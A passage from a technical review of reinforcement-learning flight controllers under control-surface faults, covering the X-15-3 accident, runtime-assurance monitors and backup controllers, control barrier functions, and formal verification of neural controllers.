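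If the elevator in the single-axis example can move 20 degrees either way, its strongest push is 40k degrees a second, and no controller can recover from an error of more than 40k degrees. That limit is 40 degrees on the healthy aircraft, 12 at 30% effectiveness and 4 at 10%. At 30%, the policy recovers from an error of 11 degrees but loses control at 13. Tests with only gentle manoeuvres would not reveal this limit, and it could first show up in a strong gust.

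The same applies to quantities the controller does not track. With ice on the wings, Dally and van Kampen's aircraft completed its climb but flew 13% slower than without ice. The automatic throttle could not supply enough power both to overcome the extra drag and to climb. Engineers would see this fault in the airspeed and thrust before they saw it in the attitude.

### The X-15-3 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. The third X-15, the X-15-3, had a controller called the MH-96 that adjusted its own gains. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, explain that the MH-96 filtered its commands to pick out oscillations at around 0.5 cycles a second, where instability was likely to appear. It cut the gain when these oscillations exceeded a threshold and raised it otherwise, so the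 gain stayed close to the highest value the aircraft could tolerate. Like an online learner, the MH-96 changed its own behaviour in flight, though it did not use reinforcement learning. Pilots generally rated it at least as highly as the fixed-gain systems on the other two aircraft.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the X-15-3 up for its 65th flight. A minute after launch, the motor of an experimental probe began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs what followed. Warning lights came on for the flight-data computer and instruments, the pitch and roll dampers disengaged, and the aircraft drifted in yaw. Adams's main attitude display was in a seldom-used mode, and he appears to have responded as if it were in its normal mode. Before Adams reported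 a spin, ground control kept telling him he was in good shape, despite erratic data and his reports of trouble.

About half a minute later the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Within seven seconds the MH-96 had entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and was driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, and Adams was killed.

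Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing started the accident and that loads from the limit cycle destroyed the aircraft. The MH-96 also contributed to the earlier trouble, because its design let an internal failure interfere with the pilot's control. But several other things had to go wrong. Managers had not required environmental tests of the probe, the pilot had no reliable backup instruments at high altitude, and ground control did not abort the mission, although aborting it would very likely have saved the aircraft. Adams also left the MH-96 engaged when he switched to manual control, and disengaging it would probably have prevented the limit cycle.

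The MH-96 was known to oscillate near its maximum gain, and the dive probably made this worse. The air at 65,000 feet, roughly where the aircraft broke up, is about twelve times as dense as at 118,000 feet, where it left the spin. So at a given speed, each degree of control-surface deflection has about twelve times the effect. As the aircraft descends, a gain that suits thin air soon becomes far too strong, like the gain of 10 on the healthy aircraft in the single-axis example.

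Dydek and colleagues offered a different reconstruction in 2008. They simulated the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two surfaces that control pitch and roll. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, entered a spin and showed a limit cycle, much like the real one. With a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft completed the same flight safely, and Dydek and colleagues conclude that such a controller would have made every X-15 flight safe.

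That conclusion is too strong. They themselves write that the disturbance degraded control only slightly, so the 80% loss is a convenient substitute for the actual fault. It is also the kind of fault their controller was designed to handle. The simulation shows that a large loss of effectiveness could have been more than the MH-96 could handle, but it leaves out the displays, the ground controllers and the pilot's decisions. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) uses reconstructed flight data and puts more weight on the combination of power, control and instrument failures. It explains more convincingly how the spin began.

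The 64 earlier flights of the X-15-3 gave little warning. Even if they had all been alike, 64 flights without a loss would rule out only loss rates above 4.6% per flight, at 95% confidence. None of them could show how the MH-96 would behave with an arcing probe on board.

### Averages that hide a crash

Most studies report error averaged over time, seeds or faults, and any of these averages can hide the loss of an aircraft. Suppose a simulated flight lasts 30 seconds with a typical error of 0.1 degrees, and elevator effectiveness falls to 10% five seconds before the end. In the single-axis example, the error has reached only 2 degrees when the recording stops. The average is about 0.2 degrees, which looks excellent, but the aircraft would be out of control within another five seconds.

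Averages over seeds combine policies that may behave very differently. The distributional policy's total error with the jammed rudder was 300%, averaged over eight seeds. Eight flights at 300% would give that average, but so would seven at 60% and one at nearly 2,000%. The average also depends on which seeds are included. Dally and van Kampen's learning curves show five seeds, all from successful runs, although only 26% of their training runs succeeded.

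Averages over faults can rank controllers in the wrong order. In Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia's tuning runs, the hybrid settings that failed with a reversed elevator had average errors of 7% to 9%, because their averages left out that fault. The settings that kept control averaged 26% to 128%, so choosing the lowest average would have meant choosing a controller that fails. It is safer to report the number of aircraft lost under each fault first, then the worst error among the rest.

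### A critic's confidence

A distributional critic predicts a range of future rewards, based on how much the results varied in training. The range does not measure how much the critic has left to learn, so a narrow range does not show that the flight will go well.

In the single-axis example, the critic's training data from the healthy aircraft include many errors of 3 degrees, all of which died away quickly and added up to about 1 degree-second of total error each. The critic therefore predicts a total of about 1 degree-second, with little spread. If the elevator is down to 10% effectiveness, the total passes 11 degree-seconds within two seconds and keeps rising. The critic's input at the first moment is the same in both cases, so its prediction for the faulty aircraft is still about 1 degree-second, with the same small spread.

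In states that never occurred in training, the predicted spread is an extrapolation and may be wide or narrow. Designers can train several critics and treat disagreement between them as a warning, which helps with unfamiliar states. But when a damaged aircraft is in a familiar state, the critics will probably agree and give no warning, because they were all trained on the same healthy aircraft.

### Failures that conventional controllers share

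Conventional controllers are also vulnerable to reversed surfaces, windup, oscillation and a gradual loss of control authority. *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System* (Tremant, 1962) reports that the X-15's ordinary stability system had a limit cycle, mainly in roll, when its gain and the air pressure on the aircraft were high. Steady offsets affect any controller without integral action. An online model with the wrong sign can cause errors in a conventional adaptive controller as easily as in a learned one. Monitors for signs of these failures can therefore serve both kinds of controller.

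Some of the failures come from learning. A conventional controller given the same incomplete measurements may also respond badly, but it will not have learned an accidental association between nose-down elevator and diving. Training with two different seeds can produce policies that differ only after a fault, whereas a linear design yields the same controller no matter who builds it. An engineer who knows that a linear controller's gain is 2 can calculate that it will fail below 25% effectiveness. For a network, that calculation is valid only near the state for which it was done, and a fault may take the aircraft to states where nobody has done it.

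## Monitors and backup controllers in flight

Many of these failures leave signs in the flight data while the aircraft can still be recovered. Runtime assurance uses other software to watch for such signs and limit what the learned controller can do. It consists of a monitor, a switch and a simpler backup controller that engineers have justified separately. It is appealing because engineers don't have to prove much about the neural network. But they do have to show that the monitor, switch and backup controller work, and a fault can affect those too.

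### One control step

With a controller that runs 100 times a second, each step goes as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor checks the command, the aircraft's motion or both, and may predict where the aircraft is heading.
3. If everything is within limits, the switch passes the command to the control surfaces.
4. If not, the switch sends the backup controller's command instead.
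5. The backup keeps flying until the monitor finds it safe to return control, or until landing.

ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which is mainly for drones, sets requirements for each part of a system with a monitor and a backup controller. ASTM is a standards organisation, and regulators decide separately how much credit to give for following the standard. The standard uses two sets of limits. The system has failed if the aircraft leaves the outer limits, so the monitor acts at the inner ones, while the backup still has some room to recover.

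Designers must also work out the system's coverage before flight:

coverage = (conditions where a monitor is assured to detect trouble) ∩ (conditions where a backup is assured to keep the aircraft safe)

The standard allows designers to use the system only inside this overlap. If the conditions include the health of the control surfaces, an unlisted fault puts the aircraft outside the coverage, because nobody can have assured a backup for that fault. The system may still save the aircraft, but the standard gives no grounds for expecting it to.

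### The Simplex architecture

The oldest common form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, in which the switch hands control entirely to the backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives a ground-collision avoidance system as an example. The pilot takes the place of the unproven controller, and the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. The US Air Force has fitted such a system to its F-16s.

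A Simplex design depends on a set of recoverable states, which *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines as states where the backup controller can take over and keep the aircraft within its limits thereafter. At each step, the monitor computes which states the aircraft could reach if the learned controller kept control for one more step. If any are outside the recoverable set, the backup takes over immediately.

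The recoverable set depends on how much force the control surfaces can produce. In the single-axis example from the section on failures, full elevator can reverse pitch errors of up to 40 degrees on the healthy aircraft, 12 degrees at 30% effectiveness and 4 degrees at 10%. Suppose the designers have the backup take over at an error of 10 degrees, which leaves a wide margin on the healthy aircraft. At 30% effectiveness the backup takes over just in time, but at 10% the error is already well beyond the 4 degrees it can reverse.

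### Control barrier functions

A safety filter changes the learned command only as much as it needs to. Many filters use a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For an aircraft that obeys ẋ = f(x) + g(x)·u, the command u has to satisfy

(∂h/∂x) · [ f(x) + g(x)·u ] ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h, so the aircraft may approach the edge quickly from far away but must slow down as it gets closer. At the edge, h may not fall at all. The function h qualifies as a control barrier function only if, in every safe state, at least one available command satisfies the inequality. The filter picks the permitted command closest to the policy's command.

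To keep the pitch error x in the single-axis example below 10 degrees, take h = 10 − x and α(h) = h. For the healthy aircraft, where ẋ = x + 2u, the inequality becomes

u ≤ 5 − x

At an error of 8 degrees, the filter would change a command of −2 degrees to −3 degrees and leave a command of −16 degrees unchanged.

In *Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions*, Autenrieb (2025) used such a filter to keep a simulated missile within its flight limits. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) shows a drawback of filtering commands directly. In a simple example, the unfiltered controller had a gain margin of 8.14 decibels, enough to guarantee stability until control effectiveness fell to about 39%. When the filter was active, the margin fell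 to zero. A filter can therefore remove the controller's tolerance of a weakened control surface at the edge of the safe region, where the aircraft most needs that tolerance.

Autenrieb and colleagues propose filtering the target the controller follows, such as the desired angle of attack, instead of the controller's commands. This preserves more of the controller's stability, but it requires a model of the aircraft and controller together, and a fault would make that model wrong too.

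Some systems avoid working out the safe region in advance and simulate the backup instead. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system for a modified F-16 that repeatedly simulates a level 180-degree turn from the aircraft's current state. The smallest safety margin during the simulated turn gives a value h, and the system then blends the commands:

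command = (1 − λ) · (pilot's command) + λ · (backup command), with λ = e^(−β·h) while h is positive

Here β sets how close to the limit the backup starts to take over. At the limit, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. In September 2024 a human pilot deliberately flew the aircraft towards altitude and airspace limits, and the system kept it inside them. The measured load overshot its limit by fractions of a g because the real actuators were more complicated than the modelled ones. The aircraft had no faults during this test, so a real fault could cause a much larger mismatch between the model and the aircraft.

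### Residuals between prediction and measurement

Limits on attitude or airspeed show that an aircraft is in trouble, but often not until late. Novelty monitors look for earlier signs that something has changed. One kind uses a residual, the same mismatch between measured and predicted response that active fault tolerance relies on. With a fraction k of elevator effectiveness left, the single-axis example gives

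residual = (x + 2k·u) − (x + 2u) = −2(1 − k)·u

A residual monitor may miss a weak elevator in steady flight and detect it only when the aircraft manoeuvres, because smaller deflections leave smaller residuals. At 30% effectiveness, an elevator deflection of −6 degrees leaves a residual of 8.4 degrees a second, which is hard to miss. A deflection of −0.1 degrees leaves 0.14 degrees a second, which sensor noise or light turbulence could easily hide.

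The simplest residual is the difference between a surface's commanded and measured positions. Marquis and Farhood suggest using it to give their policy the angle of a stuck surface. This residual can reveal a jam, but it misses lost area or ice on a surface that still moves as commanded.

Residual monitors suit unlisted faults because they require a model only of the healthy aircraft. They detect any fault that changes the aircraft's response enough. However, a gust can produce the same residual, so an alarm does not identify the cause.

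### Disagreement and distance from training data

An ensemble monitor runs several networks, trained from different seeds or on different samples of the data, and raises an alarm when their outputs differ too much. It needs no model of the aircraft, and it works best in states that training seldom or never covered, where the networks tend to extrapolate differently. But they may all extrapolate alike, and, like an ensemble of critics, they will probably agree when a damaged aircraft is in a familiar state.

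A third kind of monitor measures how far the current flight data are from the training data. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (z − m)ᵀ · C⁻¹ · (z − m)

where z holds the current measurements, m their average in training, and C how they varied together. This makes the distance sensitive to unusual combinations. Suppose z holds the elevator deflection and the pitch acceleration that follows, scaled so that each has a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 in training. If both are 2 above average, the distance is about 2. If the deflection is 2 above and the acceleration 2 below, as with a reversed elevator, the distance is about 9, although neither value is unusual alone.

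A monitor that looked only at attitude and rotation rates would miss that reversal until the aircraft reached an unusual state. Even with the right measurements, distance from the training data is a poor guide to danger. An unusually steep but harmless turn may take a healthy aircraft far from that data, and a small drift in the pitch sensor may cause a crash without the measurements ever moving far from it.

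### False alarms and delay

A monitor that checks 100 times a second makes 360,000 checks an hour. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the monitor raises about 0.36 false alarms per flight hour, or one every 2.8 hours. Each false alarm hands a healthy aircraft to the backup. If the backup lost the aircraft only once in a million handovers, false alarms alone would cause losses at 360 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition, which is one in a billion per flight hour.

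Designers can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. If the noise follows a bell curve, a threshold of about 4.9 standard deviations gives a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, and raising it to 6.3 would reduce false alarms to one in 10,000 flight hours. However, gusts produce large values far more often than a bell curve predicts, and a fault would have to produce a 29% larger residual before the monitor detected it.

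Another option is to wait for several alarms in a row. A gust lasts much longer than the hundredth of a second between checks, so it affects many checks in a row, and the monitor might have to wait half a second to outlast even a short one. Requiring just two alarms in a row would cut false alarms to one in about 2.8 million flight hours only if the checks were independent.

That delay can make a recoverable aircraft unrecoverable. At 10% elevator effectiveness, errors in the single-axis example grow at a rate of 0.6 per second, so half a second multiplies them by e^0.3, or 1.35. An error of 3 degrees when the monitor first detects the fault becomes 4.05 degrees by the time the backup takes over, just past the 4 degrees that full elevator can reverse. With a reversed elevator, the growth rate is 5 per second and the factor is about 12, so an error of half a degree grows to 6 degrees.

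The half-second has to cover every delay, including sensor lag, the switch and the time the control surfaces take to move. ASTM requires designers to measure this timing up to the end of the recovery. Designers also have to prevent a sudden jump in the commands at the handover, and should keep the system from switching rapidly back and forth.

No single threshold suits every fault. A monitor could reasonably wait before reacting to a slow drift but act within a few steps on a large residual of the wrong sign. Designers would have to decide in advance which symptoms are urgent.

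### Faults that also break the safety system

Runtime assurance is difficult mainly because the fault that defeats the learned controller may also invalidate the model behind the monitor, the filter and the backup. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that separating a checker from the controller helps only if the two fail in sufficiently independent ways. Two separate programs can still fail together if both rely on the same estimate of control effectiveness.

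The barrier filter in the single-axis example shows how this can happen. At an error of 3 degrees, the policy commands −6 degrees of elevator. The filter passes the command because its model of the healthy aircraft predicts that the error will shrink at 9 degrees a second. With only 10% of elevator effectiveness left, the error instead grows at 1.8 degrees a second. Full deflection would still reverse that growth, but the filter doesn't intervene. If the elevator were reversed, any extra deflection the filter ordered would increase the error.

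Lost travel has a similar effect. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the monitor hands over to a linear backup before the backup would reach its actuator limit. The threshold has to be below

largest available command ÷ backup gain

If a fault cut the elevator's travel from 20 degrees to 2.5, this value would fall to an eighth, but the stored threshold would stay the same. A barrier filter with correct limits would at least find that no available command satisfies the inequality. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) gives a direct test that distinguishes this case from a numerical failure in the software. The result is useful as a warning, but the aircraft still has no safe command.

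The model may be unable to represent some faults. Singletary and colleagues' model of the F-16 treats the aircraft as a point and sets sideslip to zero, so it cannot represent the steady sideslip that a jammed rudder causes. The F-16's flight controls, which carry out the system's roll and load commands, might partly compensate for such a fault.

A policy, its monitor and its backup can also share a power supply or a computer, so an electrical fault like the arcing probe on the X-15-3 could disable all three together.

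### Backups that assume less

One way to address this difficulty is to choose a backup that makes few assumptions. In the single-axis example, a linear backup with a gain of 4, twice the policy's, stays stable for small errors down to 12.5% elevator effectiveness. It assumes only that the elevator acts in the expected direction and with at least that effectiveness, so it would not help at 10% effectiveness or with a reversed elevator. But on the healthy aircraft it tolerates only 0.18 seconds of delay, about half as much as the policy.

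A backup controller can also attempt an easier task. Holding the wings level requires less control than following a climbing turn, so the aircraft may be able to do it even with ailerons too weak for the original task. But even a simple roll-and-pull manoeuvre works only if the ailerons and elevator respond in the right direction.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which the backup controller doesn't have to be proven safe in advance. Software checks the backup's planned commands during operation, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. In simulations with groups of F-16s, the design prevented collisions although the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. For a damaged aircraft, the difficulty moves from proving the backup safe to checking its commands, because the check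 still has to predict how the aircraft will respond.

A backup that uses different controls from the policy would be more independent. If the policy steers with the control surfaces, a backup that steers with unequal engine thrust could still work after a total hydraulic failure like the one on Flight 232. It would be slow and need its own tests, and designers would have to anticipate the loss of the surfaces, but not the cause.

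### Allowing for a stated loss

A filter can instead allow for a range of faults by requiring the barrier inequality to hold at every level of control effectiveness from, say, 30% to 100%. At an error of 8 degrees, the filter in the single-axis example would then require at least 10 degrees of opposite elevator instead of 3. A healthy aircraft would respond much too sharply, and the error would shrink at 12 degrees a second. If the range extended down to 10%, the designers would also have to reduce the pitch limit from 10 degrees to below 4, so the healthy aircraft would lose much of its freedom to manoeuvre.

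Behavior beyond the stated range depends on the design. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) models an actuator error as a term d added to the command. If d stays below a set bound, the aircraft remains in the original safe region. If d is larger, the theory guarantees only that the aircraft stays within a larger region, whose size depends on the error. This is better than no guarantee, but the larger region may include stalled flight. A jam can also make d very large, because d is then the full difference between the stuck angle and the commanded angle.

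*An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control* (2025) is less restrictive in normal flight because it allows for the worst parameter errors only when the aircraft is close to the edge of the safe region. *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (2024) applies a similar method to sensor faults and proves safety for every fault pattern in a given set. All of these guarantees hold only for effects within bounds or patterns specified in advance.

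### Recomputing the safe region after a fault

The remaining option is to work out a new safe region after the fault occurs. Mballo, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications*, do this for a simulated aeroplane that has lost propulsion. They compute the states from which it can still reach a landing site even in the worst wind within set bounds. Their method also lets the aircraft exceed its normal limits for a short time, as long as the total excess stays within a fixed limit, because forbidding any excess load could rule out the only safe landing.

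The calculation starts from a model of the failed aircraft. Engineers can write one in advance for a lost engine, but Mballo and colleagues point out that damage can change the aerodynamics and the centre of gravity in ways that are hard to predict.

Storing many safe regions on board and picking the closest one saves time, but engineers must have described the failures beforehand. *Real-time Trajectory Optimization of Impaired Aircraft based on Steady State Manoeuvres* (2024) adds that the regions don't necessarily shrink evenly as a fault gets worse, so interpolating between two stored cases can give the wrong boundary. Computing a detailed region in flight is slow, and the aircraft may leave the region before the calculation finishes.

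An online estimate of control effectiveness could supply the missing model, but it would need excitation, just as an adaptive controller does. The monitor would also have to account for uncertainty in the estimate. If elevator effectiveness were estimated at 30%, plus or minus 20 percentage points, a conservative monitor would have to assume 10% and use the 4-degree limit. Recomputing is therefore most useful for faults that develop slowly, or after a robust backup has already stabilised the aircraft.

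### A learned command with sliding-mode feedback

Sayyed and Sinha (2026), in *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*, combine a learned policy with a conventional controller that has its own stability proof. A filter limits the policy's command to the surfaces' allowed deflections and rates, and the total command is

u = u_policy + ζ · u_sliding

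Sliding-mode control combines the tracking error e, its rate of change and its accumulated total into one number s:

s = ė + λ₁e + λ₂∫e dt

It then pushes s towards zero in whichever direction is needed. In the proof, s changes according to

ṡ = −ζ(K√|s| + ε) · sign(s) + δ + d

where δ is the effect of errors in the learned command, d is any outside disturbance, and K and ε set the strength of the correction. If δ and d never exceed known limits δ̄ and d̄, then s always moves towards zero as long as

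ζε > δ̄ + d̄

The proof also assumes that the correction reaches the aircraft at full strength. To achieve this, the control law divides by the control effectiveness modelled for the healthy aircraft. If ε is 5, the two limits add up to 2, and ζ is 1, then surfaces that keep a fraction k of their effectiveness reduce the guaranteed push to 5k. At 50% effectiveness the push is 2.5, which is still large enough, but at 30% it is 1.5 and the condition fails. In practice, the condition would fail at a smaller loss of effectiveness than this calculation gives, because the surfaces would also deliver less of the policy's command, which increases δ.

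If a surface jams, k is zero for that control, so no value of ε is large enough. The stuck surface also adds a steady push. The design uses three surfaces to control three angles, so none is spare to replace the lost one. If a surface's response is reversed, the correction changes sign and drives s away from zero, and a stronger correction makes s diverge faster.

Another problem arises even without a fault. Sayyed and Sinha set ζ to 0 while all three angle errors are below 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), so the aircraft relies on the policy alone when it is close to its target. They set ζ to 1 when any error exceeds that limit. With ζ at 0, the condition becomes 0 > δ̄ + d̄, which is impossible. They argue that errors in the learned command were small enough in this region during training. That may be true, but it is an observation about the simulated aircraft and not part of the proof.

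In simulation, the design recovered an F-18 from 1,000 random starting conditions, usually to within half a degree of the target angle of attack. In a spin recovery, the combined controller reached the target almost as fast as the policy alone, with smoother commands, while sliding-mode control alone took 8 to 10 seconds longer. All the spin-recovery results come from one training seed, and Sayyed and Sinha did not test a control-surface fault. Their design returns to sliding-mode control alone when the aircraft enters unfamiliar states, but after a jam or reversal that backup would still use the same model, which would be wrong.

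### Tests with faults

Tests of a complete runtime assurance system on an aircraft with a faulty actuator are hard to find, even among papers from 2025 and 2026. One of the closest is a driving study, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which gave a vehicle faulty high-level commands in 36 randomised trials per method. When the commands came from a learned source, adding the monitor and fallback raised mission success from 28% to 75%, and the monitor detected 89% of the faults. The trials showed that a monitor can reject bad commands, but because the faults were in the commands and the low-level controller stayed the same, they did not test whether a backup can control a damaged vehicle.

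Work on damaged quadcopters addresses the backup controller. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) connects a fault detector to a conventional predictive controller. With a failed rotor, the drone flew through cluttered rooms and a forest. In *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure*, Al Lawati and Akhtar (2026) prove that, under their assumptions, a quadcopter that loses one rotor while on its path will stay on it. Both designs were built for rotor failure, so they are evidence that a good backup is possible once engineers have specified the fault.

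A more informative test would freeze the monitor's thresholds and the backup controller before introducing faults that the designers had held out. It would count the aircraft lost with the policy alone, the backup alone and the complete system, along with false alarms in healthy flight. If the aircraft survives every fault with the backup alone that it survives with the complete system, the policy isn't needed to fly it after damage. The policy's contribution would then be better performance in normal flight, and the case for learning as protection against faults would be much weaker.

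## Proof and simulation before flight

Before a learned controller flies, engineers can prove some of its properties and estimate others by simulation. A proof covers every state and every fault in a stated range, including combinations nobody has tried. Simulation covers only the cases engineers run, but it can use a far more detailed model of the aircraft.

### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every state the aircraft could be in after a given time. In the single-axis example from the section on failures, suppose the pitch error starts anywhere within 3 degrees of zero. On the healthy aircraft, the set shrinks to about 0.15 degrees either way after one second. If elevator effectiveness could be anything from 30% to 100%, the set shrinks only to about 2.5 degrees either way, but the calculation still proves that the error never exceeds 3 degrees for any fault in that range. The proof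 fails if the range extends down to 10%, because the error could then reach 5.5 degrees within a second.

Nobody can compute the exact set of states that a realistic aircraft flown by a neural network can reach, so software computes a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set stays within the limits, so does the modelled aircraft. If it crosses a limit, the result is inconclusive, because the modelled aircraft may never reach the states beyond that limit.

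The difficulty is to stop the computed set from growing much faster than the true one. In steps of a tenth of a second, the healthy aircraft in the example follows

next error = 1.1 × error + 0.2 × elevator deflection

The policy's deflection is −2 times the error, so the next error is 0.7 times the current one. A crude program might bound the policy and the aircraft separately. It would record that the error is between −3 and 3 degrees and the deflection between −6 and 6, but not that they always have opposite signs. Its bound on the next error would then be 1.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.5 degrees. After three steps the bound would be about 10 degrees, although the true error would be at most about 1 degree.

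Better programs keep track of how the command depends on the state. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain one widely used method, which encloses the network π between two linear functions of its input:

A₁x + b₁ ≤ π(x) ≤ A₂x + b₂

If these bounds are too loose to settle the question, the program splits the set of states into smaller pieces and bounds each one again. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once, but the number of pieces rises steeply with the number of quantities in the state. Halving the range of every quantity gives 64 pieces for six quantities and 4,096 for twelve. Each uncertain fault parameter, such as the effectiveness of one control surface, adds another quantity to split.

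### Lyapunov functions

A reachable set normally covers a few seconds of flight. To prove that an aircraft settles at its target and stays there, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V(x), which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. It works like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. At every step it has to satisfy

V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x), with κ between 0 and 1

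Suppose this holds wherever V is below some level ρ, and no step from there takes the aircraft outside the area that the software checked. Then an aircraft that starts with V below ρ stays below ρ and settles at the target. Control engineers call the region where V is below ρ a certified region of attraction.

For the single-axis example, V = x² works as the Lyapunov function. At any elevator effectiveness above 25%, V decreases wherever full elevator can still reverse the error. At 30% effectiveness, this is possible only for errors below 12 degrees, so a proof that holds for every effectiveness from 30% to 100% can cover only that range of errors.

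Faults also reduce the room for gusts. In a version of the theorem that Li and colleagues give for bounded disturbances, a disturbance can add at most ν to V in one step, and the aircraft stays in the region if

ν / κ ≤ ρ

If V falls by half at each step, ρ only has to be twice ν. At 30% effectiveness, V in the example falls by about 4% at each step, so ρ would have to be 25 times ν.

For a neural network, V is often a second network that researchers train together with the policy. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) first train until nearly every simulated flight from the estimated region settles. Because random samples can't show that the condition holds everywhere, they then search for states that violate it and train on those. For the systems they could verify, checking the result was 40 to 10,000 times faster than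 with dReal, an older general-purpose solver. These policies are trained to be provable, whereas a team that starts with a finished policy, such as Dally and van Kampen's, would have to find a V that fits it, and there may not be one that the software can check.

### What current tools can handle

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared six reachability tools on 12 standard problems, using a desktop workstation. Their own tool, CLIPPER, solved ten, more than any other. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) gives computing times for a Lyapunov method applied to a quadcopter that moves only in a vertical plane. The paper's control Lyapunov function shows that a stabilising command exists at each state in the region it covers. The table lists the problems closest to flight control.

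| Problem | Quantities in the state | Flight time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation of a rigid body | 6 | 3 seconds | Safe, proved in 2.4 seconds by the fastest tool and 3.5 by CLIPPER |
| Simplified aeroplane | 12 | 2 seconds | CLIPPER computed the set in 14.6 seconds, but the aircraft breaks its limits |
| Quadcopter | 12 | 5 seconds | No tool succeeded |
| Quadcopter in a vertical plane | 6 | Unlimited | Main Lyapunov condition proved in 5 to 8 minutes on a graphics processor, or 1 to 2 hours without one |

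The aeroplane result measures CLIPPER's speed and is not evidence that an aircraft would be safe. The model's mass and moments of inertia are all set to 1, and the network commands three forces and three moments directly, so the model has no rudder that could jam. CLIPPER computed the set in 14.6 seconds, and the only other tool to compute it took 61.1 seconds.

None of these four problems includes a component fault. They come from an annual comparison, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its latest round, which used the same 12 problems as the year before. Other work is on a similar scale. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) covers one second of flight for a linear quadcopter model with six quantities, and *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller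 Singularities* (2026) reports that verification of neural Lyapunov functions extends to systems with six to twelve quantities.

For a business jet, the equations of motion and the number of time steps are probably bigger obstacles to proof than the size of the network. Dally and van Kampen's inner-loop policy has two layers of 64 units, while the quadcopter's controller in the table has three. In Akinwande and colleagues' tests, CLIPPER never needed to split cases inside a network, because most of the looseness came from the equations of motion. A realistic Citation model has more complicated equations, including tables of aerodynamic data. Its controller also acts 100 times a second, so 30 seconds of flight takes 3,000 steps, compared with 20 to 50 for the problems in the table.

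### The model in the proof

A proof applies to the equations that engineers gave the verification tool. For example, one problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the equations of a quadcopter with a small neural network trained to approximate them. A tool can prove that the controller stabilises this approximation without proving anything about the quadcopter.

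Engineers can allow for the difference between the model and the aircraft by treating it as a disturbance with a stated limit. In the single-axis example, they might allow 1 degree a second for gusts and modelling errors. But if the elevator loses 90% of its effectiveness, a 6-degree deflection produces 10.8 degrees a second less than the model predicts. This is far outside the allowance, so the proof no longer applies.

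Within its range, a proof is better evidence than any number of tests because it covers every value, including those between test points. A proof for 30% to 100% effectiveness could cover a held-out value that nobody simulated, or an unforeseen cause whose effect is modelled, but it can't cover a jam unless the equations include one.

### Policies that change in flight

Online learning makes proof harder because the changing parameters become part of the state. An incremental model of only the three rotation rates, with three control surfaces, has nine numbers in each of F and G and 21 different ones in the uncertainty matrix P. With the nine in Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia's trainable layer W, that adds 48 quantities to the state, not counting the critic, when the tools in the table struggle with twelve.

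A simpler approach is to limit how far the parameters can move and prove stability for every value they could take. Suppose online learning can move the gain in the single-axis example anywhere between 1 and 8. Ignoring delays, the aircraft is stable at every gain in that range only if more than 50% of the elevator's effectiveness remains, because a gain of 1 fails below that. With the gain fixed at 2, the limit is 25%. The proof has to hold for the worst gain that learning could produce, so it can't count any benefit from learning a better one. It can show that adaptation within a range does no harm, but proving that adaptation helps requires analyzing the learning itself. With several axes, the proof also has to cover changes between settings, as it does for blended controllers.

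### Searching for the worst case

Simulation is the usual alternative. Konatala and colleagues, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft, write that adaptive control has little theory for setting stability margins. They therefore used worst-case search before flying an online-learning controller on a real Citation II. The procedure has four steps:

1. An optimiser tunes the controller's settings for a set of aircraft models.
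2. A second search looks for the combination of model errors that hurts the controller most.
3. The designers add that worst case to the set and tune again, repeating the loop until the search finds nothing unacceptable.
4. A large batch of random simulations then gives a statistical measure of the final design.

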